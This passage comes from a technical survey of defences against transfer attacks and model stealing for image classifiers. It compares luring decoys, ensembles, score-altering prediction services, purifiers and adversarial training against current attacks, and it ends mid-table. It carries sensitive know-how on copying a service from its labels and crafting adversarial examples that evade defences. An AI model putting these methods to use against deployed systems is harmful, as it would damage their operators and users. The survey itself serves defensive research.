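Gradient redirection works best, but the copy still classifies about 84% of the pictures correctly, so an attacker could probably use it to craft adversarial examples. Adaptive misinformation raises the copy's error rate by only 1 to 3 points, presumably because few of these queries look different from the service's training pictures.

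A service might do more by planting a particular weakness in the copy. Mazeika and colleagues showed that gradient redirection can teach a copy to give a chosen answer to one secret picture, although they assumed that the service knew the copy's weights. Shan and colleagues found that copies of a trapdoored model inherited its trapdoor, so a service could perhaps use a similar method to make attacks on the copy easier to recognise. This remains a guess, because the secret-picture test did not involve adversarial examples.

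Other work aims to alter scores with less computation. Khaled, Dhaouadi and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Defense Against Model Stealing Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks*, use the top probability to decide whether to return unaltered scores or apply a reverse sigmoid. This method requires no stand-in network. Newer defences against copying include *MISLEADER* (2025), which uses ensembles of distilled models (networks trained on another network's outputs), and *D-ADD* (2025), a plug-in for existing models.

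### Ignoring the scores

An attacker can ignore the scores and train the copy on the top class alone. If a defence preserves the top class for every picture, the attacker gets the same labels as from an undefended service and trains the same copy. Such a defence therefore cannot reduce transfer below what an attacker achieves with labels alone.

Lee and colleagues accept this limit and try to hold attackers to it. On CIFAR-10, attackers who tried to work with the altered scores reached only 10% agreement by copying the defence's formula and 22% by training another network to recover the true scores. Attackers who used only labels reached 78%, close to the 82% reached with full scores from an undefended service.

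The effect of withholding scores depends on the task. Orekondy and colleagues found that training the copy on labels alone lowered its accuracy by 0.2 points on CIFAR-10, but by as much as 23.4 points on images of 200 bird species. The scores of the wrong classes probably carry much more information when there are so many similar classes.

Defences that sometimes change the top class resist label-only copying better, but they do this by giving some users wrong answers, not by altering the scores alone. On CIFAR-10, prediction poisoning lowered a label-only copy's accuracy by 9 points when the service could change the top class. When it had to keep the top class, the attacker recovered up to the full accuracy of an undefended copy. Mazeika and colleagues found that label-only training raised their attackers' error rate in most settings but protected the copy against the more aggressive versions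 of the defence.

Attackers can also recover part of the ranking from labels. In *Black-Box Dissector*, Wang and colleagues (2021) train a copy on labels and use it to find the region of a picture that most supports the top class. They then cover that region and query the service again. If the picture contains evidence for a second class, the service may now return that class. In one photograph, different regions supported "Anna hummingbird" (probability 0.136) and "common yellowthroat" (0.117), so covering the hummingbird region could reveal the runner-up.

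They also train the copy on its own average predictions for randomly covered pictures, which makes it less sensitive to wrong labels. The table shows the percentage accuracy of label-only copies of a CIFAR-10 classifier after 30,000 queries. KnockoffNets is a simpler attack that labels unrelated photographs. The defences are at the strongest settings tested.

| Defence | Service | KnockoffNets copy | Black-Box Dissector copy |
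|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.6 | 74.4 | 80.5 |
| Adaptive misinformation | 85.1 | 55.0 | 74.4 |
| Prediction poisoning | 89.5 | 58.0 | 79.2 |

Both defences work well against the simpler attack. Against the stronger attack, prediction poisoning lowers the service's accuracy by 2 points and the copy's by only 1.

### Transfer from label-only copies

*Black-Box Dissector* also reports how often adversarial examples crafted on these copies fool the service. In this test, the service ran a ResNet-34, returned only labels and used no other defence. The attack was PGD with a budget of 8/255. ActiveThief is a copying attack that selects informative queries by choosing either varied pictures or pictures for which the copy's predictions are uncertain. All figures are percentages.

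| Copying method | Accuracy of ResNet-34 copy | Transfer from ResNet-34 copy | Transfer from VGG-16 copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| KnockoffNets | 74.4 | 57.9 | 42.9 |
| ActiveThief, varied pictures | 74.2 | 57.4 | 16.5 |
| ActiveThief, unsure pictures | 74.2 | 63.6 | 55.4 |
| Black-Box Dissector | 80.5 | 76.6 | 67.0 |

Withholding every score did not prevent transfer. With the best copying method, about three quarters of the adversarial examples fooled the service when the copy had the same design as the service's model, and two thirds did when the copy was a VGG-16.

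A copy's accuracy also doesn't fully predict how often its adversarial examples transfer. The two ActiveThief copies are equally accurate, but examples from one transfer 6 points more often. Pictures the copy is unsure about may reveal more about where the service's decision boundaries lie, which matters more to an attacker than correct answers on easy pictures.

These experiments don't show how much protection the service gained by withholding its scores. Measuring this would require repeating the attacks with a copy trained on full scores and with an ordinary classifier trained without the service's outputs. If adversarial examples from the ordinary classifier transferred equally well, the attacker would have gained nothing by copying the service, so altering the scores could not prevent any transfer. The experiments also don't show whether examples from copies trained on altered scores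 transfer less well than those from label-only copies. But an attacker can choose either method, so the service's protection depends on the more effective one.

### Does making the attack more expensive help?

Defenders can reply that forcing attackers to use labels is worthwhile because labels carry less information. On CIFAR-10, Lee and colleagues needed 4,800 queries with unaltered scores to reach 78% agreement, and 19,200 with labels alone. On MNIST, an attacker using 300 digits and full scores reached 97% agreement, while one using 19,200 digits and only labels reached 96%.

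The extra cost is small. In 2018, image-recognition services charged about $1 to $10 per 1,000 queries, so the CIFAR-10 attack would have cost $5 to $48 with scores and $19 to $192 with labels. A query limit could be a bigger obstacle. Suitable pictures may also be scarce, as Lee and colleagues point out for medical records and photographs of employees. In those cases, an attack that needs 64 times as many pictures may be impossible.

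Lee and colleagues give another reason to limit attackers to labels. A copy trained only on labels learns the service's top classes fairly quickly but takes longer to learn its other scores, which could make the copy less useful for crafting adversarial examples. The transfer rates in *Black-Box Dissector* show that such copies can still be dangerous after 30,000 queries, although copies trained on full scores might have been more dangerous.

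Some services go further than altering scores and withhold most of them. In 2022, according to Mazeika and colleagues, OpenAI's language-model service returned 2% of its models' probabilities and AI21's returned 0.03%. Hiding scores also deprives honest users of information, and neither hiding nor altering them affects an attacker who trains a source model on public data without querying the service.

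### Misleading attackers who search with scores

Score changes are more effective against an attacker who uses the scores directly and never builds a copy. A score-based query attack makes a small change to the picture, keeps it if the returned scores show a smaller lead for the true class, and otherwise discards it and tries another. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2022) note in *Adversarial Attack on Attackers* that such attacks can succeed within dozens of queries.

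One defence slightly adjusts the logits so that a change that helps the attacker appears to hurt. Suppose cat leads dog by 3.0 points, and the attacker tries a change that reduces the lead to 2.9. If the service returns scores in which cat leads by 3.1, the attacker discards the useful change. On CIFAR-10, with a perturbation budget of 8/255, a WideResNet with this defence kept 80.6% accuracy after 2,500 queries from Square, a standard attack that relies on returned scores, compared with 67.4% for an adversarially trained network.

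The defence hardly changes the service's predictions and makes its confidence scores more accurate, but this limits how far it can mislead an attacker. It can make a lead of 2.9 look like 3.1, but not a lead of 0.1 look like 3. An attacker who compares pictures that differ more might therefore see the true trend. *Dashed Line Defense*, a 2026 AISTATS conference paper, reports that adaptive attacks can bypass even the best earlier defence that adjusts a finished model's outputs, and proposes a replacement designed to resist them.

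Adjusted logits also give no protection against a finished adversarial example from another model.

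## What do these defences cost in clean accuracy?

Reordering the wrong classes doesn't have to reduce clean accuracy, because the top class can stay the same. In practice, the luring decoy is 2 to 6 percentage points less accurate than the model it imitates, and prediction services that alter their scores often lose some accuracy. Ensembles with diversity training and networks with flatter scores are about as accurate as ordinary ones, or slightly more accurate.

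The table compares each method's percentage accuracy on unaltered test images with that of a matching undefended model. The methods use different networks, so only comparisons within a row are fair.

| Method | Data set | Undefended | Defended | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luring decoy (T) | MNIST | 99.1 | 97.4 | −1.7 |
| Luring decoy (T) | SVHN | 96.1 | 92.0 | −4.1 |
| Luring decoy (T) | CIFAR-10 | 89.3 | 85.3 | −4.0 |
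| Luring decoy (T) | ImageNet | 71.3 | 65.3 | −6.0 |
| ADP, three members | MNIST | 99.68 | 99.72 | +0.04 |
| ADP, three members | CIFAR-10 | 93.22 | 93.44 | +0.22 |
| ADP, three members | CIFAR-100 | 69.65 | 70.20 | +0.55 |
| ADP, five members | CIFAR-10 | 93.6 | 93.8 | +0.2 |
| Complement objective, ResNet-110 | CIFAR-10 | 92.44 | 93.01 | +0.57 |
| Complement objective, ResNet-110 | CIFAR-100 | 70.78 | 72.10 | +1.32 |
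| Complement objective, ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 75.3 | 75.6 | +0.3 |
| Guided complement entropy, α = 1/3 | MNIST | 99.20 | 99.33 | +0.13 |
| Guided complement entropy, α = 1/3 | CIFAR-10 | 92.01 | 92.82 | +0.81 |
| Guided complement entropy, α = 1/3 | CIFAR-100 | 68.10 | 68.25 | +0.15 |
| Output code of 2,000 numbers | MNIST | about 99 | 99.1 | about 0 |
| Gradient redirection | CIFAR-10 | 94.0 | 93.0 | −1.0 |
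| Prediction poisoning | CIFAR-10 | 91.6 | 89.5 | −2.1 |
| Adaptive misinformation | CIFAR-10 | 91.6 | 85.1 | −6.5 |

The last two rows show results for the strongest settings tested in *Black-Box Dissector*. With gradient redirection, the service provider decides in advance how much accuracy to give up.

### Inserting a network or changing the ranking?

The luring decoy could lose accuracy simply because P alters M's input, or because the luring loss forces P to reorder the classes. The C_E decoy helps separate these effects because its P learns to copy M's scores. The gap between M and C_E is the accuracy lost by inserting P, and the gap between C_E and the luring decoy is the accuracy lost by reordering. The table gives accuracies in per cent from *Luring of transferable adversarial perturbations in the black-box paradigm*.

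| Data set | M | C_E | Luring | Cost of inserting P | Cost of reordering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.1 | 98.2 | 97.4 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| SVHN | 96.1 | 91.9 | 92.0 | 4.2 | −0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 89.3 | 86.0 | 85.3 | 3.3 | 0.7 |
| ImageNet | 71.3 | 67.9 | 65.3 | 3.4 | 2.6 |

On SVHN and CIFAR-10, inserting P accounts for nearly all of the accuracy loss. The 0.7 points lost to reordering on CIFAR-10 amount to 70 of the 10,000 test images, and retraining the decoys might change that number. On ImageNet, reordering itself clearly lowers accuracy.

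The CIFAR-10 figure may also be low because Bernhard and colleagues used a λ of 0.15 there and 1 on the other data sets. With a λ of 1, reordering might have reduced accuracy more on CIFAR-10, but it might have prevented more transfer.

How inserting P affects clean accuracy depends on how the defender trains P. On SVHN, the Auto decoy, whose P only reproduces its input, kept 95.0% accuracy, 1.1 points below M. On CIFAR-10, Stack, which retrains P and M together, reached 90.2%, slightly above M. Extra layers therefore don't have to lower accuracy, although Stack did lose 3.6 points on SVHN.

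### Who loses accuracy?

If a company runs M alone on its servers and installs T on the devices it sells, accuracy drops only on the devices. A drop of a few percentage points can mean many more mistakes when the original model is very accurate. On SVHN, the error rate doubles from 3.9% to 8.0%. Luring doesn't make T itself harder to fool, so the devices' owners get no protection in return.

Adding adversarial training lowers clean accuracy for all users, because it changes M. On CIFAR-10, M's accuracy fell from 89.3% to 79%, and the luring decoy built on the adversarially trained M reached 78%. On SVHN, M's accuracy fell only to 93%, but its decoy's fell to 87%.

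A company that runs both models and raises an alarm when they disagree has a different problem, which is false alarms on ordinary pictures. Bernhard and colleagues don't report how often these occur, but their figures imply a minimum. They give the accuracy of each model and the share of test pictures that both classify correctly, which they call agreement. Subtracting the agreement from M's accuracy gives the share that only M gets right, and subtracting it from T's accuracy gives the share that only T gets right. The models disagree on all of these pictures, so

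minimum false-alarm rate = accuracy of M + accuracy of T − 2 × agreement

On CIFAR-10, this is 89.3 + 85.3 − 2 × 82.2 = 10.2%. The last two columns of the table are calculated the same way and are not published measurements.

| Data set | Agreement on the true class | Minimum false alarms | Maximum false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 96.9 | 2.7 | 3.1 |
| SVHN | 91.7 | 4.7 | 8.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 82.2 | 10.2 | 17.8 |
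| ImageNet | 61.4 | 13.8 | 38.6 |

The minimum leaves out pictures that both models get wrong, which also cause an alarm if the two wrong answers differ. Both models are wrong on 24.8% of ImageNet pictures, so the alarm rate there could be anywhere from 13.8%, if they always make the same mistake, to 38.6%, if they never do.

Some of these alarms are useful even without an attacker, because they flag real errors. On ImageNet, M is wrong and T is right in at least 3.9 of the 13.8 points. But if attacks were rare, false alarms would far outnumber real ones. If one CIFAR-10 picture in every 1,000 were adversarial and the system caught every one, there would be at least 100 false alarms for each real one, and a person checking them would soon have reason to ignore the system.

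### When the whole network can adapt

Diversity training makes the individual members of an ensemble less accurate. In Pang and colleagues' three-member ensembles, it raised the members' average error from 8.5% to 9.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 35.7% to 39.6% on CIFAR-100. The ensembles still made slightly fewer errors than ordinary ones, presumably because their members' mistakes overlapped less. Running just one member to save money would lose this benefit and give a less accurate classifier than training that network alone.

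Chen, Wang and colleagues found that the complement objective raised the accuracy of all five network designs they tested on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, by 0.05 to 1.55 points on average, but they didn't compare it with an ordinary network that also gets two weight updates per training step. The improvement on ImageNet is even less certain, because they took the undefended network's accuracy from an earlier publication and trained the new network with a different recipe.

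The effect of guided complement entropy on clean accuracy depends on the exponent α. Chen, Liang and colleagues found that an exponent of 1/3 slightly improved accuracy on every data set, but 1/2 lowered it by 1.2 points on CIFAR-10 and 8.7 points on CIFAR-100. An exponent of 1/5 gave the best accuracy on both. They tested robustness only at 1/3, so their experiments don't show whether 1/5 offers the same protection.

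Networks with longer output codes were more accurate. Kim and colleagues report 96.8% accuracy on MNIST with ten numbers per class and 99.1% with 2,000. On CIFAR-10, their adversarially trained network with codes reached 89.4%, compared with 87.3% for an adversarially trained network released by another team. Since they didn't train both networks themselves, differences in training could explain the gain.

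The comparison is less favourable in their experiment with a stolen CIFAR-10 model, which reached 80.2% accuracy when retrained with codes and 85.6% when retrained with one-hot labels. They kept the convolutional layers frozen in the version with codes, which may be why it did worse. Networks trained from scratch in the same experiment reached 48.0% with codes and 48.3% without. Codes, like luring, may reduce accuracy more when most of the original network has to stay unchanged.

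A prediction service can choose how much accuracy to give up. Mazeika and colleagues tested gradient redirection on CIFAR-10 at accuracy losses of 1, 2 and 5 points, and the attacker's copy had error rates of 16.4%, 21.5% and 23.4%, respectively. The second point of lost accuracy raised the copy's error by 5.1 points, but the next three raised it by only 1.9, so a service would gain little from giving up more than two points.

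### Confidence and second choices

Accuracy depends only on the top class, so it doesn't measure damage to the other scores, such as poor calibration. A classifier is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, it should correctly classify 80% of the pictures to which it assigns a probability of 0.8.

The papers on luring, ADP, flatter scores and output codes don't report calibration, but the ADP loss gives reason to expect underconfidence. With three members and ten classes, the ideal training output under this loss gives the true class a probability of 0.59, while the CIFAR-10 ensemble has a test accuracy of 93.4%. For CIFAR-100, the same equation gives about 0.37, while the ensemble's accuracy is 70.2%. Real outputs may differ from this ideal. If the ensemble is only underconfident, its owner can correct much of this by sharpening all the probabilities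 by the same amount, which doesn't change their order.

The direction of any error in the luring decoy is harder to predict. The loss rewards a large gap between the top class and the class M ranks second, but allows another class to score almost as high as the top one. T could therefore be more or less confident than M.

Mazeika and colleagues point out that a defence for a prediction service can preserve every answer and still destroy the information in the scores, for example by making all the probabilities nearly equal. They therefore also measure the total change in the scores, which can be at most 2. The reverse sigmoid often preserves accuracy, but they leave its results out of their comparison at fixed accuracy losses because it changed the scores by more than 1. In the earlier worked example, it lowered the confidence in cat from 0.95 to 0.53. A customer who acts only on answers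 with confidence above 0.9 would discard that correct answer.

A classifier's ranking below the top class matters when people choose from a list, as in an app that suggests five possible species for a photograph of a bird. Researchers often measure top-5 accuracy, the share of pictures for which the true class is among the five highest. Suppose M ranks fox first and dog second for a photograph of a dog. The luring loss trains T to push dog down, perhaps to the end of the list, where a user choosing from the top five would no longer see it. T's top-5 accuracy on ImageNet could thus fall by more than the 6 points it loses in top-1 accuracy. Bernhard and colleagues report only the top-1 loss.

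If ADP and the flattening methods worked perfectly, all the wrong classes would tie, and their order in such a list would be arbitrary. Real networks don't reach this point, and one result suggests that the order can remain useful. Chen, Wang and colleagues also used the complement objective to train a network that translates English into Vietnamese. They compared choosing the top word at each step with beam search, which keeps several high-scoring partial translations and so depends on the lower ranks as well. Beam search raised the network's BLEU score, a measure of similarity to human translations, from 25.7 to 26.4, about as much as it did for an ordinary network (25.5 to 26.1). But the new network did best when the search kept three candidates, and the ordinary one when it kept ten, so the lower ranks may have become less informative.

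### Computing time

P is a small network for MNIST, but not for photographs. Going by the layers that Bernhard and colleagues list for CIFAR-10, P has about 14.8 million weights, slightly more than M, and needs about seven times as many multiplications per picture as M does. T therefore takes about eight times as much arithmetic as M, and running both M and T takes about nine times as much. On ImageNet, P needs about 12 billion multiplications per picture, even though M is MobileNetV2, which was designed to run on phones.

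Luring probably doesn't save training computation on CIFAR-10, although Bernhard and colleagues present it as a way to avoid the heavy computation needed to train many white-box defences. If a full backward pass takes twice as much arithmetic as a forward pass, a rough count puts training P on one picture at 24 forward passes through M, compared with about 23 for adversarial training with ten attack steps. Training P also took 216 epochs, compared with 200 for the original M. Luring still has the advantage of needing no labels.

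The other training methods add less computation. Guided complement entropy requires no extra passes through the network, while the complement objective made training take 1.6 times as long. Neither slows the finished classifier. Like an ordinary ensemble, an ADP ensemble is slower than a single network because it runs every member on every picture.

Prediction services have to run their defence on every query, because they can't be sure which customers are attackers. Prediction poisoning needs a separate backward pass through the stand-in network for each class, or 200 passes per picture for the bird species classifier. Mazeika and colleagues reduced this to roughly the computation of four forward passes, regardless of the number of classes. But their stand-in network has to train on the attacker's queries, so a service that constantly receives new queries would have to keep retraining it.

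## How do these defences compare with others and hold up against current attacks?

Tests of transfer attacks have become much stricter since 2025, but none of the main evaluations reports a separate result for a defence that changes the output ranking. They focus on adversarial training and on purification, which cleans an image before the classifier processes it. Attacks that fool an ordinary network nearly 90% of the time seldom fool an adversarially trained one if the attacker's source model is ordinary. They succeed more often if the source model is also adversarially trained, so a ranking-based defence would add the most protection in that case.

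### Defences that act on other causes of transfer

Several older methods work directly on gradients or non-robust features. Most of their results date from 2019 to 2023 and used attacks that researchers have since improved, so they are more useful as history than as evidence of how well the methods resist current attacks.

Adam and colleagues use gradient regularisation, which penalises the cosine between two models' gradients. A wider angle weakens the transferred step whichever wrong class it targets, while a new ranking may only redirect it. Gradient regularisation is weaker against an attacker who steps along the average of all the models' gradients. If K gradients have equal length and are all at right angles, this step raises each model's loss 1/√K times as fast as a step along that model's own gradient, so for small changes the attacker needs a perturbation about √K times as long.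 That is 1.4 times as long for two models, somewhat less than the factor of two that Adam and colleagues allow, and twice as long for four.

*TRS* adds a second aim, which is to make the models smooth. A short calculation shows why. Suppose two models' gradients both have length B and the cosine between them is c. A perturbation of Euclidean length epsilon can then raise the sum of the two losses by at most

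epsilon × B × √(2 + 2c) + β × epsilon²

where β limits how quickly either gradient changes as the picture changes. To fool both models, the attacker has to raise both losses. Turning the gradients from parallel (c = 1) to perpendicular (c = 0) lowers the first term by only 29%, while halving their length halves it. If the models are jagged, β is large and the limit guarantees almost nothing. *TRS* training therefore penalises both the cosine between the gradients and the longest gradients it can find near each picture. Its theorems use similar reasoning to put an upper limit on the probability of transfer between smooth, accurate models.

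DVERGE, the method of Yang and colleagues, works on non-robust features instead. Each training step uses two pictures, such as a cat and a truck:

1. Alter the truck slightly, within a budget, until an inner layer of one ensemble member responds to it much as it does to the cat.
2. Train the other members to classify the altered picture as a truck.
3. Repeat with a different member in the first role.

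The altered truck contains faint patterns that the first member associates with cats, so the others learn not to rely on those patterns. Unlike ADP, DVERGE trains directly on the members' weaknesses, which may be why attacks transferred between its members much less often in Yang and colleagues' tests.

All three methods make a defender's own models differ from one another, and none of their losses includes an outsider's model. DVERGE may still help against attacks built on such a model, because its ensemble members stop using brittle patterns that the outsider's model probably uses.

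Another approach is to train n models that share few adversarial examples and deploy one at random. If an attacker obtains one of them, crafts an example that always fools it, and sends that example to a randomly chosen model, the chance of success is

1/n + (1 − 1/n) × t

where t is the transfer rate between the models. With five models, this is 24% if t is 5%, but 72% if t is 65%. Random choice adds little unless the models' weaknesses really do differ, and Wang, Zheng and colleagues give the same warning about defences that switch between modules. Retries are another problem. If the service picks a new model for every submission, an attacker with five models to contend with has at least an 89% chance of success within ten tries. Giving each customer one permanent model prevents this, but the attacker can still use a source model from outside the set.

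*Defending Against Transfer Attacks From Public Models* (Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues, 2023) focuses on attackers who download a public source model, which is their most convenient option. The researchers craft adversarial examples on a few public models and train the target to classify them correctly. They tested this defence against 24 public models and 11 attacks. On ImageNet, their model kept 62% accuracy under the strongest transfer attack, compared with 36% for the best adversarially trained model. Its clean accuracy was 78%, compared with 80% for an undefended model. This is an impressive trade-off, and it is measured by correct answers, not just disagreement between models. The defence's weak point is an attacker who trains a private source model in a way that the public models don't represent.

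### A recent purifier

*MAPE* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to purification. Like the luring decoy, its method places a trained network in front of a classifier with frozen weights, but this network is part of the protected system and is meant to subtract the attacker's perturbation.

The network trains on a mixture of clean and adversarial images. It estimates the perturbation in each image, subtracts it, and passes the result to the classifier. The loss is the classifier's cross-entropy, so the network learns to produce images that the classifier labels correctly, even if they differ from the originals.

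A network trained on adversarial images from only one source model would learn to remove only that model's kind of perturbation, so Liu, Xie and colleagues switch between several pre-trained sources. After each batch, they choose the next source with probability proportional to the product of two scores. The difference score is larger for sources unlike the current one, and the usage score is smaller for overused sources. Suppose two candidates have difference scores of 0.3 and 0.7 and usage scores of 0.8 and 0.2. The products are 0.24 and 0.14, so the first candidate has a 63% chance of selection even though it is more like the current source.

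The method measures how much two models differ by comparing the distributions of their output scores, which could miss the differences that ranking-based defences create. If the scores for all classes go into a single distribution, as the formula suggests, then two models that both give cat a score of 0.70 but swap the scores of dog and truck count as identical.

With a ResNet-34 as the target, Liu, Xie and colleagues report defence rates above 95.1% on CIFAR-10 and above 71.5% on Mini-ImageNet, averaged over transfer attacks from several source models. An attacker who expects a purifier can include one in the source model, which has made a large difference in attacks on other purifiers.

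### Adversarial training as the baseline

Any new defence has to improve on adversarial training, which already stops most transfer from ordinary source models. The main evidence is in *RobustBlack*, which tested attacks on 5,000 ImageNet images with a perturbation budget of 4/255. One of these attacks, LGV, trains the source model further at a high learning rate, saves copies along the way, and crafts adversarial images against the whole collection. Its success rate fell from 87.39% to 2.17% against a defence from 2020, and other runs in the paper gave 1.3% to 2.9% against a robust ResNet-50.

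A larger budget helps the attacker only somewhat. At 16/255, LGV fooled the ordinary ResNet-50 on 99.7% of images and the robust one on 15.2%. Using five times as many steps raised its success rate against the robust model by about one percentage point. TREMBA, which also queries the target, reached 32.7%.

White-box rankings can overstate how well defences that mix robust and ordinary networks resist transferred attacks. One such combination ranked second on the RobustBench leaderboard, which measures resistance to white-box attacks, but at 4/255 LGV fooled it 2.6% of the time, compared with 1.0% for the top-ranked robust network. *RobustBlack* attributes this to the ordinary half of the combination, which resembles the attacker's ordinary source. The luring defence has the same weakness when tested without adversarial training, because its hidden model is an ordinary network. Ordinary ADP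 ensembles share this weakness.

How defences compare also depends on the attack. The benchmark of Wang, Ge and colleagues includes five defended targets:

- an adversarially trained network
- HGD, a denoiser trained to undo a perturbation's effect on the classifier
- randomised smoothing, which classifies noisy copies of a picture and takes a vote
- NRP, a purifying network
- DiffPure, which adds noise and removes it with a diffusion model, the kind of network used to generate pictures

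The table gives the percentage of pictures each target misclassified when the attacks used a ResNet-50 source and a budget of 16/255.

| Attack | Adversarial training | HGD | Smoothing | NRP | DiffPure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative FGSM | 39.7 | 5.9 | 26.2 | 42.3 | 8.7 |
| Momentum | 40.6 | 17.9 | 27.4 | 58.5 | 13.3 |
| GRA | 49.7 | 73.6 | 43.1 | 75.4 | 41.3 |

HGD looks like the best defence against iterative FGSM but is almost the worst against GRA. Adversarial training shows the opposite pattern, with a high error rate that barely changes. Much of that 40% error rate probably comes from mistakes the network makes on unaltered pictures, since the measure counts every wrong answer. *RobustBlack* counts only pictures on which the attack changes the prediction, which is one reason its percentages for adversarial training are much lower and can't be compared with these.

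HGD's error rate is 18% under the momentum attack but 74% under the newer GRA attack. Luring was tested only against older attacks, so this result adds to the doubt about whether it can withstand current ones.

### When the attacker's model is robust too

Most of these tests assume an ordinary source model, which makes adversarially trained targets look more robust than they are. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* tested nine attacks on 163 target models, using both undefended and defended source models. On CIFAR-10, the best attack from an undefended source raised the defended models' average error rate by 4.6 percentage points, while the best attack from a defended source raised it by 17.2 points, or 3.73 times as much. On ImageNet, the increase was 3.7 points with an undefended source and about 8 points with a defended one.

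*RobustBlack* found the same effect for its strongest target. BASES, which queries the target to decide how to weight its source models, succeeded 1.3% of the time with ordinary sources and 12.6% with robust ones. LGV was an exception. Its extra training destroys the source's robustness, and *RobustBlack* measured 0% white-box accuracy for the copies of the source that LGV attacks. Copies made by another method, which doesn't change the weights, averaged 52% accuracy.

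*Defense That Attacks* trained 36 network designs adversarially and compared them with ordinary versions. Its transfer test used eight sources and sixteen larger targets, with a budget of 16/255. The table shows the targets' average accuracy in per cent, so a lower number means more transfer.

| Source | Robust targets | Ordinary targets |
|---|---|---|
| Robust | 13.2 | 26.6 |
| Ordinary | 48.1 | 32.9 |

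The robust targets classify 48% of images correctly when the attack was made on an ordinary source model, but only 13% when it was made on a robust one. *Defense That Attacks* explains this using maps of which pixels influence each model. On a photograph of an ostrich, a robust network depended on the head, body and legs, while an ordinary one depended on feather texture and background. If robust networks all rely on the same meaningful parts of a picture, an attack on those parts should transfer between them. This explanation is plausible, but a few example maps aren't enough to establish it.

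The studies disagree about whether attacks on ordinary targets transfer better from robust or ordinary sources. Robust sources do better in the table, but ordinary sources do much better in the other two studies, by an average of 35 points in *RobustBlack*. The most likely reason is the amount of adversarial training. *Defense That Attacks* trained its models with a budget of only 2/255, which made them mildly robust, and Zhang, Hu and colleagues had already found that attacks transfer well from such models. It then attacked with a budget eight times as large. The other studies used more heavily trained sources and smaller attack budgets. Because training, budget and attack method all differ, no single experiment settles the question.

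An attacker who knows whether the target is defended can choose a matching source model, so a defender might hope to gain by keeping that secret. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* treats the choice as a game. These are the targets' error rates, in per cent, for one attack on ImageNet.

| Attacker's source | Undefended target | Defended target |
|---|---|---|
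| Undefended | 58.16 | 30.01 |
| Defended | 34.84 | 36.41 |

If the defender announces a defended model, the attacker uses a defended source model and the error rate is 36.41%. If the defender keeps the choice secret and deploys an undefended model 21.5% of the time, the attacker can achieve an error rate of at most 36.07%, which is 0.34 points lower. Across all nine attacks and both data sets, secrecy never lowered the error rate by more than 1.04 points, and in seven of the 18 cases it made no difference. When the attacker could also pick the best attack, secrecy made no difference on CIFAR-10 and lowered the error rate by 0.18 points on ImageNet.

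The game considers only whether a defence exists, not which one it is. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* suggests that mixing several unrelated defences might help much more. Deploying disjoint models at random is based on the same hope.

### Weaknesses shared within a family

Wang, Zheng and colleagues argue that defences with the same aim tend to have the same weaknesses, so breaking one endangers the rest. To measure this, they mapped whether brightening each pixel would raise the loss, lower it, or barely change it. The maps were similar across different robust classifiers but had almost nothing in common across ordinary ones.

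Among four robust ImageNet classifiers of different designs, a plain PGD attack with a budget of 4/255 transferred between 1.4% and 13.6% of the time across pairs of models. The average was 5.8%, about the same as for OPS, an attack built specifically to transfer. These rates are low because the models are hard to fool even directly. A direct attack on the robust vision transformer succeeded on 42% of images, while examples made on another robust transformer succeeded on 13.6%, about a third as often.

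The overlap was larger in systems that answer questions about pictures. Wang, Zheng and colleagues kept the language model fixed and changed only the network that processes the picture. Adversarial examples made against one robust network changed the answers of a system using a different robust network 11.6% of the time, compared with 12.8% for a direct attack. Examples made against the ordinary version of the network almost never worked on the robust ones.

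Purifiers did worst of the defences. The tests placed eight of them, from simple blurring to diffusion models, in front of the same ResNet-50. An attack that ignored the purifiers succeeded on 16.5% of pictures on average. When the attackers added DDIM, a fast diffusion purifier, to their source model, the average rose to 79.5%, even though they hadn't examined the eight targets. The published averages, 25.7% and 80.4%, also include the classifier without a purifier.

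This attacker had the exact classifier behind every purifier, which is a large advantage. Someone attacking MAPE in front of an unknown network would have to guess both parts. Even so, a careless choice of source can mislead. The attack succeeded against DiffPure 63.6% of the time with DDIM in the source but only 7.4% of the time with a simple blurring filter instead, so a researcher who had tried only the filter would have concluded that DiffPure was safe.

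### Have ranking-based defences faced these tests?

As far as the published results show, these defences have not been compared with others or tested against current attacks. None of the nine robust models tested in *RobustBlack* was a luring decoy, an ADP ensemble or a network with output codes, and nor was any of the five defences in the benchmark by Wang, Ge and colleagues. *Defense That Attacks* compares only ordinary and adversarial training. Wang, Zheng and colleagues studied robust classifiers, purifiers and robust image encoders. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* took its defended models from RobustBench and averaged their results, so it gives no separate figure for any method of this kind.

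Label smoothing, which flattens the wrong-class scores, comes closest to an exception. The strongest models tested in *RobustBlack* combine it with adversarial training, large-scale pre-training and several other techniques. The study did not include the same models trained without label smoothing, so the contribution of smoothing is unknown.

Earlier work tested ADP against copied models and against AutoAttack, with mostly poor results. Those tests predate most of the attacks in current benchmarks, and they did not use robust source models against an adversarially trained ADP ensemble. Luring has not been tested against either kind of attacker.

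### A fair test

A useful test would check whether a ranking method improves an adversarially trained target, since almost any method looks helpful on an undefended network. The test should compare four versions of each target: ordinary and adversarially trained, each with and without the ranking method. Luring never changes the protected model, so its four versions would be decoys trained with or without the luring loss and placed in front of an ordinary or a robust model. Training each version several times would show how much the results vary by chance.

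An added defence can do little more to protect a robust model against attacks transferred from ordinary source models. If these attacks succeed against a robust ImageNet model only about 2% of the time, the defence can lower that rate by at most about two percentage points. Attacks from robust source models leave more room for improvement, particularly on CIFAR-10, where the most effective source model increased error by 17 percentage points.

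The attacker needs several kinds of source model:

- Independent models, both ordinary and robust, trained on public data without contacting the target.
- Copies trained on the target's answers, using labels alone and using scores if the system returns them.
- A reproduction of the defence, since an attacker can read the paper that describes it.
- Whatever the defender releases, such as a decoy.

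The defence's result is its accuracy against the most effective of these. An average would reward a defence for stopping attackers who chose badly.

The attacks should include PGD, for continuity with earlier work, and recent methods such as GRA, OPS and VNI-FGSM. Researchers should run each attack until more steps stop helping, and confirm that it fools the source model it was crafted on. The tests should assume the attacker knows the defence. The table lists changes suggested by each method's published weaknesses.

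| Defence | How the attack should adapt |
|---|---|
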